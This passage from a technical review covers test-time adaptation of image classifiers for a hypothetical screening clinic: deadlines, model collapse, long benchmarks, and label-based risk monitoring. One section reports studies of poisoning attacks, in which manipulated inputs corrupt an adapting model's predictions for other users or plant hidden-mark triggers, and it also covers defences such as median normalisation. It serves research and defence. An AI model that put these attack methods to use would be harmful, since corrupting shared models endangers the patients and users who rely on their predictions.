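Delay is more important for a video camera or a robot. Researchers usually let a method finish adapting before they give it the next batch, so a slow method loses nothing. Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods on the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, resetting the network between kinds, and applied time pressure in three forms:

- **Deadlines.** A new batch arrives every 40 to 160 milliseconds, and a method that is still busy can miss it. The score is the share of batches served times the accuracy on them.
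- **Fading value.** A correct answer loses half its value if it takes a set time, between 50 milliseconds and one second.
- **A fixed budget.** Adaptation may use between 1 and 32 seconds of extra computing in total. After that, the model stays as it is.

Testing the 15 kinds of damage at 16 levels of time pressure gave 240 comparisons. CMF, which filters images and pulls the updated weights back towards the source model, was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 kinds of damage without time pressure. Across the 240 comparisons, it was the most accurate in only 29 and did worse than no adaptation in 79. EATA without its penalty was the most accurate in 103, although it didn't come first on any kind of damage without time pressure. The next table shows the results at the tightest deadline.

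| Method | Accuracy without deadlines | Batches served | Accuracy on those batches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.7% | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| EATA without penalty | 48.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

Even with perfect accuracy on the batches it served, CMF would have scored only 25.1%, less than recomputing statistics scored. When batches arrived more slowly, at one every 160 milliseconds, the methods ranked almost the same as they did without deadlines.

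An operator who switches adaptation off should restore a complete earlier state, because stopping adaptation does not undo it. In the budget test, Tent used up a one-second budget after 18 of 781 batches. Its accuracy on the remaining batches was 0.1%, far below the source model's 18.2%, because it had discarded the source statistics and computed new ones from too few images. The simpler version of SHOT, which keeps the source statistics, reached 32.2%.

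The team used one random seed and each method's default settings, so small differences in rank mean little. Time pressure also changed the rankings on other networks and datasets and on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. Different methods won in those tests, so an operator with tight deadlines has to measure candidates on the actual hardware.

### Adapting with a batch of one

A clinic that wants an immediate answer for each image cannot wait for a batch, but batch normalisation gets poor statistics from a single image. In Niu, Wu and colleagues' test on noisy photographs, Tent and EATA without its penalty both reduced accuracy from 2.2% to 0.1% at a batch size of one. Keeping a window of the 32 previous images raised EATA's accuracy to 30.8%. This remedy needs few extra resources, but the statistics still depend on the order in which images arrive.

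Hwang and colleagues avoid batch statistics altogether. Their method, OriTTA, takes its targets from the source model before deployment:

1. For each class, it creates an artificial image by adjusting pixels until the model confidently predicts that class. From these images and the last layer's weights, it calculates a central point in the feature space and an ideal point for each class.
2. When a real image arrives, the model predicts its class. If the image's features are close enough to that class's ideal point, a training step adjusts the network's scales and shifts to align them better.
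3. A memory holds one image per class. The method regularly pulls the features of these images towards their ideal points, so that classes missing from the stream do not drift.
4. Every 200 images, the current model classifies the memory again. If more than a quarter of it falls into one class, OriTTA can restore the source parameters.

Hwang and colleagues compared OriTTA with six other methods at a batch size of one. They tested four networks on shuffled and blocked streams, with and without a reset between types of image corruption. OriTTA had the highest average accuracy in all 16 combinations. For a ResNet-50 on shuffled ImageNet-C with resets, it reached 49.6%, compared with 46.9% for the next best method, ReCAP.

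OriTTA was also more reliable. In 100 runs on foggy photographs, accuracy fell below 5% in 33 runs with ReCAP, 66 with DeYO and 62 with SaTeen, two other recent methods. It never fell that low with OriTTA, but it didn't with the older EATA and SAR either. Processing all 750,000 images took 5.4 hours with OriTTA, 12 hours with SAR and 1.3 hours without adaptation.

CoTTA performed no better than chance in these tests, but it had worked with single images in its own street-scene experiment. In that experiment, the model made a prediction for every pixel, and the CoTTA team had cut the learning rate to an eighth. Hwang and colleagues used CoTTA's released settings, so the chance-level result may partly reflect a learning rate meant for larger batches.

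OriTTA would not work unchanged on the screening classifier. With two classes, a healthy model fills half of the memory with each class, which is already above the one-quarter share that triggers a reset. Hwang and colleagues, who tested only artificial damage, also say that their rule for accepting features is too strict when there are few classes, and that a last layer trained on very uneven classes may not have the geometry they assume.

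### Setting the learning rate without labels

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the parameters. An operator cannot just choose the rate that gives the lowest entropy, because a model that gives every image the same answer with full confidence has an entropy of zero.

Tent starts from the source model's training settings and lowers the learning rate proportionally for smaller batches. Other rules can work better with other optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into updates. OriTTA uses the Adam optimiser, and Hwang and colleagues scale its learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so going from one image to 64 multiplies the rate by 8 instead of 64. With the proportional rule, their model changed too quickly at batch sizes of 16 or more and collapsed under every kind of damage.

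Choosing these defaults still required labels from other data. Niu, Wu and colleagues chose EATA's factor of 0.4 by comparing results on labelled noisy photographs, then kept it for their other experiments. Hwang and colleagues selected OriTTA's constants on one benchmark setting before using them everywhere. The clinic can choose its own settings by replaying past shifts for which it has labels. If it has none, it should start with a low learning rate and few adjustable parameters, which limits both the possible damage and the possible gain.

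### Language and vision-language models

Most language models have no batch normalisation, so they cannot be adapted by recomputing batch statistics. Entropy losses and teacher copies can still be used, at least when the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. *CTTA-T* (2025) uses a teacher and a student model for text understanding. Unlike CoTTA, it resets randomly chosen teacher weights to their source values and does not reset the student's, to avoid disturbing the weights that matter most for prediction.

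Vision-language models compare an image with text descriptions of the classes, and the descriptions take the place of the last layer's weights. A method can therefore adapt the text prompt to a single image and leave the network unchanged, as Shu and colleagues did in 2022. Discarding the adapted prompt undoes the change. The worked entropy example still applies, because a more confident match between image and description can be wrong.

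Adapting a model that generates free text is harder because there is no short list of classes from which to calculate SHOT's averages or fill OriTTA's memory. High entropy over the next word may also mean only that there are several good ways to phrase the same answer, so a filter like EATA's could reject text even when the model is not uncertain about the answer.

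## How adaptation damages a model

Unlike a frozen model, a model that adapts at test time may train on its own misclassifications, which changes how it classifies later images.

### The feedback loop

The damage usually builds up like this:

1. The model gives an image the wrong class with fairly high confidence.
2. The update makes the model more confident in that answer, because neither entropy nor a pseudo-label depends on the correct one.
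3. All images pass through the same parameters, so similar images also move towards the wrong class, and some of them cross the decision threshold.
4. The next batch contains more predictions of that class, and these drive the next update.
5. After many batches, the model predicts only a few classes, with high confidence and a high error rate.

The loop can start even if every prediction is right. With two classes, the score can be written as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the log-odds of cancer. A training step that reduces entropy moves $z$ by an amount proportional to

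$$z\,p\,(1-p),$$

which is positive when $z$ is positive and negative when $z$ is negative. Each score therefore moves further in the direction it already leans. Now suppose the only adjustable parameter is a number $b$ that is added to every $z$. It moves by the average of these amounts over the batch, so the more common class usually determines its direction.

Suppose a batch contains nine healthy images with $z=-2$ and one cancer image with $z=1$, and the threshold is 0.5. All ten predictions are right at first. The table shows what happens with a learning rate of 1 if every batch is like this one.

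| Updates | Score of each healthy image | Score of the cancer | Average entropy | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0 of 10 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 1 of 10 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 1 of 10 |

The model misses the cancer from the seventh update on. The cancer's $z$ is then negative, so the cancer adds to the drift. The model does not recover on its own, because once it is nearly certain, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and further updates hardly change the model.

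A real network has thousands of adjustable scales and shifts, but it can fail in the same way. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving the model. One moves all predictions towards a dominant class, as in the example. The other makes the network's raw outputs larger, which raises confidence in every prediction. The risk is greater with a weak source model because more of its predictions are already wrong.

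The operator may not notice any of this. The adaptation loss falls, as it does when adaptation works, and the labels that would reveal the errors may not arrive for months. The operator can see a change in the mix of predicted classes, but its cause is unclear. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) points out that an operator without labels cannot tell whether predictions are skewed because the model has collapsed or because the data are skewed. If the clinic's recall rate fell from 5% to 3%, the model might be drifting, or the women screened that month might be healthier.

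The change can also be sudden. Lim and colleagues tracked ten classes while EATA, without its penalty, adapted a model to a long stream of damaged photographs. At first the model predicted many classes, but the range narrowed abruptly, and eventually the model predicted none of the ten.

### Why entropy minimisation helps at first

The loop alone cannot explain why Tent can improve accuracy. The usual explanation is that confident predictions are mostly right, so reinforcing them helps. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *The Entropy Enigma* by removing every noisy photograph that the model had initially classified correctly and adapting it to the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 with all the images included. Removing every image whose correct class was among the model's top ten guesses still left a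 gain of 7.9 points.

Their explanation concerns the network's internal features. They ran Tent for up to 50,000 updates on many sets of damaged photographs and measured how clearly the features of these images formed separate clusters, and how far the clusters lay from the average features of each class in undamaged photographs.

At first, the feature clusters tightened and stayed close to the old class averages, and accuracy rose. Later, they kept tightening but moved away from those averages, the last layer's class boundaries did not move with them, and accuracy fell. Clustering improved in more than 98% of cases, including those where accuracy fell, so well-separated features are not evidence that a model is still accurate. In the later phase, the distance from the old averages was a better guide, and changes in that distance had a correlation of −0.79 with changes in accuracy.

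An operator cannot use these correlations across datasets to predict when a particular model will start to decline. The number of updates before the decline varied with the data, and measuring the distance requires reference images that many operators do not have.

A shift in the data can also merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical imaging, finds that entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong groups. For example, if noise from scanner B gives faint tumours nearly the same features as dense healthy tissue, entropy minimisation tightens the merged cluster and makes the two harder to separate.

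### A test long enough to show the damage

Researchers used to test adaptation on one kind of image damage at a time, or on 15 kinds in a row. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a longer test called Continually Changing Corruptions. It applies two kinds of damage to each photograph and gradually strengthens one while weakening the other, as when fog turns to rain.

Some combinations of damage are much harder than others, which would make a slow decline difficult to see. The team therefore measured a frozen network's accuracy on every combination, using more than 463 million damaged photographs. They then chose sequences that kept this accuracy roughly constant, at about 34% for the easy level, 17% for the medium level and 2% for the hard level. Each level has nine runs, one for each pairing of three orders of damage with three speeds of change. A run contains 7.5 million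 photographs, or about 117,000 batches of 64.

The next table compares accuracy on this benchmark with accuracy on an earlier test, which ran through the 15 kinds of damage once and used 750,000 photographs.

| Method | Earlier test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
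| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |

Press, Schneider and colleagues define collapse as accuracy below the frozen model's, even if the adapted model still predicts many classes. By that definition, six of the seven published methods that trained the network collapsed on at least one level. EATA was the exception, but it also collapsed with a different type of network, a vision transformer, where its accuracy on the medium level was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the frozen model.

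Recomputing the statistics for each batch never made the model perform worse than the frozen version. This method keeps nothing from earlier batches, so errors cannot accumulate.

The earlier test was too short to reveal most of these failures. CoTTA's accuracy was already declining when the test ended, but was still almost twice the frozen model's. EATA without its penalty showed no sign of trouble. Some kinds of damage were also harder than others, and the resulting swings in accuracy hid gradual declines. The test included only abrupt changes, so it didn't measure how the methods coped with slow ones.

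Errors accumulate with the number of updates, so the model's decline depends on how often the clinic updates it. At 1,000 images a week, the clinic would need 144 years to process 7.5 million images, which amounts to about 117,000 updates at one per 64 images. If it updated the model after every image, it would make 52,000 updates a year and pass 117,000 in the third year. In the earlier test, Tent had fallen below the frozen model after fewer than 12,000 updates. These counts are only a rough guide, since a smaller learning rate would slow the decline and the benchmark contains only artificially damaged images.

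### Newer methods on the same benchmark

Lim and colleagues reran newer methods on the benchmark in March 2026, all with the same code base. The next table covers the methods that do not reset the whole model at fixed intervals, tested on a ResNet-50 as in the previous table.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Below the frozen model on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% | – |
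| ROID (2024) | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% | No level |
| SAR (2023) | 37.9% | 22.3% | 2.0% | No level |
| PeTTA (2024) | 36.9% | 22.6% | 6.0% | No level |
| EATA (2022) | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% | Hard |
| CMF (2024) | 49.3% | 40.6% | 0.9% | Hard |
| EATA without penalty (2022) | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% | Hard |
| CoTTA (2022) | 17.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% | Easy and medium |
| ViDA (2024) | 12.7% | 5.8% | 0.4% | All levels |
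| RoTTA (2023) | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% | All levels |
| PALM (2025) | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% | All levels |

Newer methods are not reliably safer. PALM, the most recent method in the table, has the lowest accuracy on every level. COME, a 2025 add-on, reduced ROID's accuracy to 0.12% or 0.13% on every level, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. A result this extreme may be partly due to unsuitable settings.

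The drop in accuracy from 1.3% to 0.9% on the hard level hardly matters in itself, because the frozen model is useless there too. The vision transformer is a more informative comparison because its frozen version still gets 14.8% right there.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Below the frozen model on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% | – |
| REM (2025) | 66.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% | Hard |
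| CMF | 61.5% | 51.5% | 1.8% | Hard |
| ROID | 60.9% | 52.2% | 14.3% | Hard, narrowly |
| C-MAE (2024) | 51.2% | 43.5% | 26.9% | Easy |
| EATA without penalty | 45.1% | 33.7% | 1.2% | All levels |

All five methods did worse than the frozen model on at least one difficulty level. ROID's shortfall is too small to mean much, because its results on the hard level varied by about eight points between runs, and REM's varied by about ten. CMF's loss of 13 points is clear, even though it was well ahead on the other two levels. An operator who had tested CMF only on moderately difficult data would have had no warning of this loss.

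The three methods that continued to outperform the frozen model on the ResNet-50 all use the source model to limit how far adaptation changes the model. ROID repeatedly mixes the source weights into the adapted ones, PeTTA penalises departures from the source model, and SAR can restore the original parameters. CMF also pulls the weights back towards a reference model, but it gradually updates that reference with the adapted weights, which may be why it protects the model less on long, difficult streams.

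Results for the same method can differ considerably between studies. EATA scored 8.7% on the hard level in the 2023 tests and 0.8% in Lim and colleagues' tests, both with a ResNet-50. A published score is therefore weak evidence that a method will be stable with an operator's own model and settings.

### Why a slowly moving teacher only delays the damage

CoTTA and several later methods try to break the loop with a slowly moving teacher. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, a September study, show that this mostly buys time. CoTTA's rule for updating the teacher gives, after $n$ updates,

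$$\theta'_n = \alpha^n\theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{\,n-i}\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the source weights and $\theta_i$ for the student's weights after update $i$. With the usual $\alpha = 0.999$, the source weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. By then, the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including whatever they learned from wrong labels. It then produces worse labels for the next student, so the loop continues more slowly.

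The experiment tested CoTTA's training loss without its other safeguards on the 15 kinds of image corruption in ImageNet-C, going through them either once or 20 times in a row. The comparison was a teacher with fixed weights that still recomputed the normalisation statistics for each batch.

| Teacher | One pass | Average over 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly moving | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% |

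The frozen model scored 18.0%. With the moving teacher, accuracy was already declining after two or three passes, which a single-pass test would have missed.

Sójka and colleagues then compared the two kinds of teacher in four complete methods (AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL) on five long streams, using batch sizes of 10 and 64. With moving teachers, accuracy was at least one point below the frozen model's in 21 of the 40 combinations. With fixed teachers, this happened in three, all with batches of 10. Small batches make the normalisation statistics less accurate and increase the number of updates, which may explain why they caused more failures.

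On the long ImageNet-C stream with batches of 64, however, a fixed teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%, because it prevented some useful learning. But the ordinary version depended heavily on the learning rate, and a rate ten times higher reduced its accuracy to 4.1%. A slower teacher, with $\alpha = 0.9999$, also beat the fixed one over 20 passes but was well below it by 100 passes.

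Average accuracy can also hide damage to individual cases. The study counted negative flips, which are images that the source model classifies correctly but the adapted model gets wrong. In the clinic, a negative flip could be a cancer that the source model would have caught. With CoTTA, negative flips increased with every pass, whereas with a fixed teacher their rate stayed constant.

The study's results for PeTTA also conflict with those of Lim and colleagues, who found that it scored above the frozen model on all three levels. Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4% for PeTTA and 16.8% for the frozen model on Continually Changing Corruptions with batches of 64.

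### Poisoned inputs

An adapted model trains on whatever its users submit, so someone could also damage it deliberately. A manipulated image can spoil the model's predictions for other people's images, an attack that security researchers call poisoning. If the model were frozen, the image would affect only its own prediction.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of how malicious inputs affect other users' images in the same batch. The attacker knows the model's current parameters and can read the other images, as a malicious insider might, but has no access to the training data. In one version, the attacker tries to make the model give a particular wrong answer for a particular image. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 achieved this in at least 92.8% of trials with each of six adaptation methods.

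In another version, the attacker tries to cause as many wrong predictions as possible. Twenty malicious images raised Tent's error rate on the untouched images from 45.5% to 75.0%.

Most of this harm came through the normalisation statistics, which all images in a batch share. Recomputing these statistics, the safest approach on the long benchmark, was therefore the most vulnerable to these attacks, and the ten-image attack succeeded against it 99.5% of the time. This harm lasts for one batch, but poisoned parameter updates can also affect later batches.

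*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker with much less information. The attacker can submit images and knows roughly what kind of data the model was trained on, but sees neither its parameters nor its predictions. Ten poisoned images still cut one adapted model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. When a tenth of the images in a stream were poisoned, accuracy fell by 6.1 points.

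### How realistic the attacks are

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that these studies may overstate the danger. A cloud service does not normally show users its current parameters or other customers' images. An attacker also has to share the stream with honest users and cannot submit all the poisoned images before adaptation begins. The attack by Wu and colleagues ignores the limits on what a user can see, and the one by Cong and colleagues ignores the limits on how an attacker can submit images.

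Su and colleagues adapted the older attacks to these limits and designed two new ones. Their attacker knows the original model but has to estimate how it has changed since. The table gives error rates for honest users on CIFAR-10-C, where the frozen model's error rate was 43.8%.

| Method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted | Worse of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
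| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

The older attack became much weaker under realistic conditions, which supports the argument. But the new attacks work under the same limits, and they made Tent and EATA worse than no adaptation at all, while barely affecting CoTTA and ROID. The severity of the risk therefore depends heavily on the method. It also depends on the data. On ImageNet-C, even a poisoned Tent had an error rate of 78.0%, slightly better than the frozen model's 82.1%.

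The clinic's images all come from its own scanner, so an attacker would need access to its network or help from staff. A cloud service is more exposed if it puts images from many hospitals in one batch or maintains one adapted model for all of them. Sites that adapt separately but regularly merge their models also share the risk. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) found that poisoning at one site can harm others in such a system, even if the attacker has limited knowledge, and that more frequent merging increases the harm.

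### Defences against poisoning

Filtering out uncertain predictions, as EATA does, helps less against attacks that produce confident wrong predictions. Su and colleagues added defences one at a time to plain entropy minimisation. An entropy limit cut the error rate from 73.9% to 35.9% when the poisoned images produced uncertain predictions, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% when they produced confident wrong ones. Also training the model to give consistent answers on altered versions of each image lowered the two rates to 20.1% and 24.0%. Adding a slowly updated teacher model brought both to about 20%, close to the rate without an attack.

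These results come from a stream of ordinary length. Slowly moving teachers only delay the accumulation of errors, so they may offer less protection against a longer attack. An attack designed with knowledge of the defences might also be more effective than the two tested.

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the batch's median instead of its mean during normalisation. An attacker can move the mean as far as they like with a single extreme value. If nine values are 1 and an attacker sets the tenth to 101, the mean rises from 1 to 11, but the median stays at 1. The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious.

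MedBN reduced the success rate of attacks on a chosen image from 91.5% to 0.4% for Tent when 20 images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C were malicious. The protection was incomplete on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, where the success rate fell from 72.4% to 18.4%. One reason may be that MedBN still uses a mean to calculate the spread of the values, which extreme values can distort. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but substantially reduced accuracy. MedBN itself somewhat reduces accuracy when there is no attack. With recomputed statistics, the error rate rose from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C and from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C.

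Wu and colleagues made their attack less successful by mixing the training statistics with those of the batch and by starting from a model trained to resist manipulated images. An attacker with enough malicious images could still succeed. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defence that can be added to existing adaptation methods.

An operator can also limit how far the effects of a poisoned image spread. If each hospital has its own batches and its own adapted model, an outsider at one hospital cannot affect predictions at another. A method that adapts to one image and then discards the change prevents any image from affecting another. If the method keeps its updates, a poisoned image can still affect later ones, even when images are processed one at a time.

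Poisoning can also be hard to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that makes the model misclassify only images carrying a particular hidden mark, while its other predictions look normal. Monitoring average confidence or the mix of predicted classes could easily miss the attack.

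## Setting a failure limit and testing it with labels

An adapted model can do well for months and then decline, so the clinic should decide what counts as failure before it switches adaptation on. If it waits for the results, it will be tempted to choose a limit that the model happens to meet. The clinic must choose which mistakes to count and how heavily to weight them, what to compare the model with, how large a rise in risk to accept, which groups of women to check separately, and over what period to average.

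### What to measure

The clinic's loss might count a missed cancer as 1 and a needless recall as 0.05. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) set out an alarm rule that several later methods extend. The rule requires the loss to have an upper limit. The log loss has no limit because it becomes infinite when the model gives the correct answer a probability of zero. The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, stays between 0 and 1 and still rises when predicted probabilities drift away from actual frequencies.

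Some measures change a lot even when the model is no worse. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) studied models that predict which American borrowers will repay their mortgages early. A common measure for such models is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen early repayer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other borrower. Xu simulated repayment outcomes for each month's actual loans, keeping the relation between scores and repayment fixed. The simulations reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUC for a regularly retrained model, with a 95% interval of 57% to 100%. An alarm on monthly AUC would therefore respond mostly to chance and to which loans were active that month.

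Xu instead tracks two problems that call for different responses. If the model predicts the wrong number of repayments, the bank recalibrates it. If higher scores no longer go with early repayment as strongly as they should, the bank reviews the model. In data from 2016 to 2025, the monitor on the number of repayments raised an alarm in January 2018 for both the retrained model and a frozen one. The test for a weakened relation between scores and early repayment never raised an alarm.

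The baseline matters as much as the loss. Suppose the source model makes errors on 5% of images from scanner A. On scanner B, a frozen copy makes errors on 9% and the adapted model on 8%. The adapted model's error rate is then 3 points higher than the source model's on scanner A, but 1 point lower than the frozen copy's on scanner B.

| Baseline | Limit | Adapted model at 8% | What a breach would mean |
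|---|---|---|---|
| Source risk plus a tolerance of 2 points | 7% | Fails | The model performs worse than validation promised |
| Frozen model on the same images | 9% | Passes | Adaptation is doing harm |
| Fixed requirement | 10% | Passes | The model is unfit for use |

The clinic needs more than one of these limits. If it compared the model only with the frozen copy, it would accept an error rate of 30% as long as the frozen copy's was 31%. But the model may be unable to meet a limit based on source risk if scanner B produces poorer images.

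The tolerance can be a number of percentage points or a proportion of the source risk. A proportion is often better for rare errors. If the source model misses 1% of cases, a tolerance of five percentage points would let that rate rise sixfold.

Averages can hide a failure in one group. If the error rate rises from 5% to 25% among a tenth of the women and stays at 5% for the rest, the overall rate reaches only 7%. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild decline confined to one topic in a system that scores a language model's answers. A pooled monitor never detected the decline, whether a costly judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic could detect it with the same number of scores. However, separate monitors have to share the allowance for false alarms, so with five groups and an overall allowance of 5%, each group gets 1%. Each monitor also has fewer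 labels than a pooled one.

### Averaging since launch or over a recent window

Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 50% after 1,000 steps, with one case per step and a limit of 15%. Leaving chance aside, the average since launch passes the limit after $n$ more steps, when

$$\frac{0.10\times 1000 + 0.50\,n}{1000+n} > 0.15,$$

which first happens at $n = 143$. An average over the last 100 steps passes it when

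$$\frac{0.10\,(100-n) + 0.50\,n}{100} > 0.15,$$

which first happens at $n = 13$. If the jump came after 10,000 steps, the running average would need 1,429 more steps, but the window would still need 13. Averaging since launch therefore makes a monitor slower the longer the model has worked well.

A short window, by contrast, can exceed the limit by chance. With a true error rate of 10%, a window of 100 cases contains more than 15 errors about 4% of the time. The first 1,000 steps contain ten separate windows, so the chance that at least one exceeds the limit before anything has changed is about one in three. Checking after every step would make such false alarms more likely.

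The running risk measures how much harm the model has done since launch, while the windowed risk is more relevant to the clinic's decision about whether to use the model today. The clinic can monitor both, but the windowed version needs a test that accounts for chance.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary 95% confidence bound has a 5% chance of being wrong if the clinic calculates it once, at a time fixed in advance. If the clinic recalculates the bound every week and stops the model the first time the bound crosses the failure limit, each week adds another chance of error.

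Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a standard 90% lower bound on streams of random values whose true mean was 0.6. When they calculated the bound once, it was too high in about 10% of trials, as intended. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of streams in which it had been too high at least once soon passed 10%. Li tested a common check of whether an automated judge still agrees with human scores. The check repeats a 5% significance test on a rolling window after every new score, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. In another test, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change had happened.

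One remedy is to divide the allowance among the looks. With an allowance of 5%, the first look might get 3%, the second 0.8%, and so on, with the total never exceeding 5%. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because successive looks share most of their data.

A confidence sequence is a more efficient solution. It is a series of bounds that hold at all times at once. If $\bar R_t$ is the running risk after $t$ steps, a lower confidence sequence $L_1, L_2, \dots$ satisfies

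$$\Pr(\bar R_t \ge L_t \text{ for every } t \ge 1) \ge 1-\delta_T.$$

The 95% applies to the whole series, so the clinic can check after every batch and stop at any time. The margin at each check is therefore wider than it would be if the clinic checked only once.

### Raising an alarm once harm is shown

Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into an alarm rule, often called supervised risk monitoring because it uses true labels:

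1. Before deployment, the operator measures the model's average loss on a calibration set and calculates an upper bound $U_0$ on the source risk. This bound is too low with probability at most $\delta_S$.
2. After each labelled case or batch, the operator updates the lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk.
3. The alarm goes off when $L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

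If the running risk never exceeds the source risk by more than $\varepsilon$, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. This is because the alarm can then go off only if $L_t$ is above the true running risk or $U_0$ is below the true source risk, and the probabilities of these two errors add up to at most that bound. If the maximum risk is fixed in advance, the operator replaces $U_0 + \varepsilon$ with that maximum and needs no source data.

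The guarantee assumes a bounded loss, a calibration set drawn at random from the source distribution, and independent labelled cases. Four images of one woman are not independent, so the clinic should count women instead of images. The main advantage of labels over images alone is that the rule makes no assumption about the kind of shift and allows the distribution to change at every step.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the rule on a network that recognises handwritten digits, setting the limit at a ten-point rise in its error rate. Of three kinds of image damage, only moving the digits within the frame consistently pushed the error rate past the limit, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye.

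Schirmer and colleagues extended the rule to models that keep adapting. The lower bound then uses the losses of the successive adapted versions, while the baseline remains the source model's risk on source data. An alarm means that the adapted model is performing worse than the source model did in validation, but the frozen source model might now be doing even worse. To find out whether adaptation is the cause, the clinic can run a separate test on the difference between the adapted and frozen models' losses for the same women.

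The guarantee also limits only false alarms, not the delay in detecting a real breach. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 calibration cases gave a margin of about 2.5 points on the source risk. With a tolerance of five points, the lower bound had to exceed the measured source error by 7.5 points before the alarm went off. Larger breaches are easier to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is shorter when risk rises more.

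An operator can avoid the slow response of a running average by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee. If each test is allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed only to be at least 20 steps, which is less than five months of weekly checks. False alarms can be much rarer than this minimum implies. When Xu simulated 144 months in which the relation between scores and repayment stayed the same, a restarted test of this kind raised a false alarm in about 6% of runs for the retrained model.

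### Two burdens of proof

Suppose the clinic has labels for 200 randomly chosen women. The model is wrong for 24 of them, an error rate of 12%, and the limit is 15%. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, gives a one-sided 95% margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times 200}} \approx 0.087.$$

The lower bound is therefore about 3% and the upper bound about 21%. Each is valid for a single check of the data, and a confidence sequence would be wider. The clinic has not shown whether the model is above or below the 15% limit. Exact bounds for right-or-wrong outcomes are tighter, at about 8% and 16.5%, but the limit still falls between them.

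Under the rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas, a model stays in use unless there is evidence of harm. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead requires evidence that the risk is acceptable. The system lets a model make predictions only while an upper bound on its risk over a recent window is within the limit, and otherwise switches to a fallback.

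| | Stop once harm is shown | Run only while safety is shown |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for stopping | Lower bound above the limit | Upper bound above the limit |
| Error that the guarantee controls | Stopping an acceptable model | Running an unacceptable one |
| 24 errors in 200 cases | Keep running | Stop |
| No labels at all | Keep running | Stop |

Showing that a model's error rate is below the limit takes many labels when the rate is close to it. If the observed error rate stayed at 12%, the clinic would need about 1,700 labels to bring the Hoeffding upper bound below 15%. At 250 women a week, that would take almost seven weeks if every woman's result were labeled. The rate of missed cancers is much harder to test, because only women with cancer count toward it. At two cancers a week, collecting even 200 cases would take about two years.

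*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma et al., 2025) describes a test that presumes the model is unsafe and declares it safe once enough evidence has accumulated. If the data distribution never changes, that result continues to hold. Under distribution shift, last year's labels cannot show that the model is safe today, so the operator has to keep collecting new ones.

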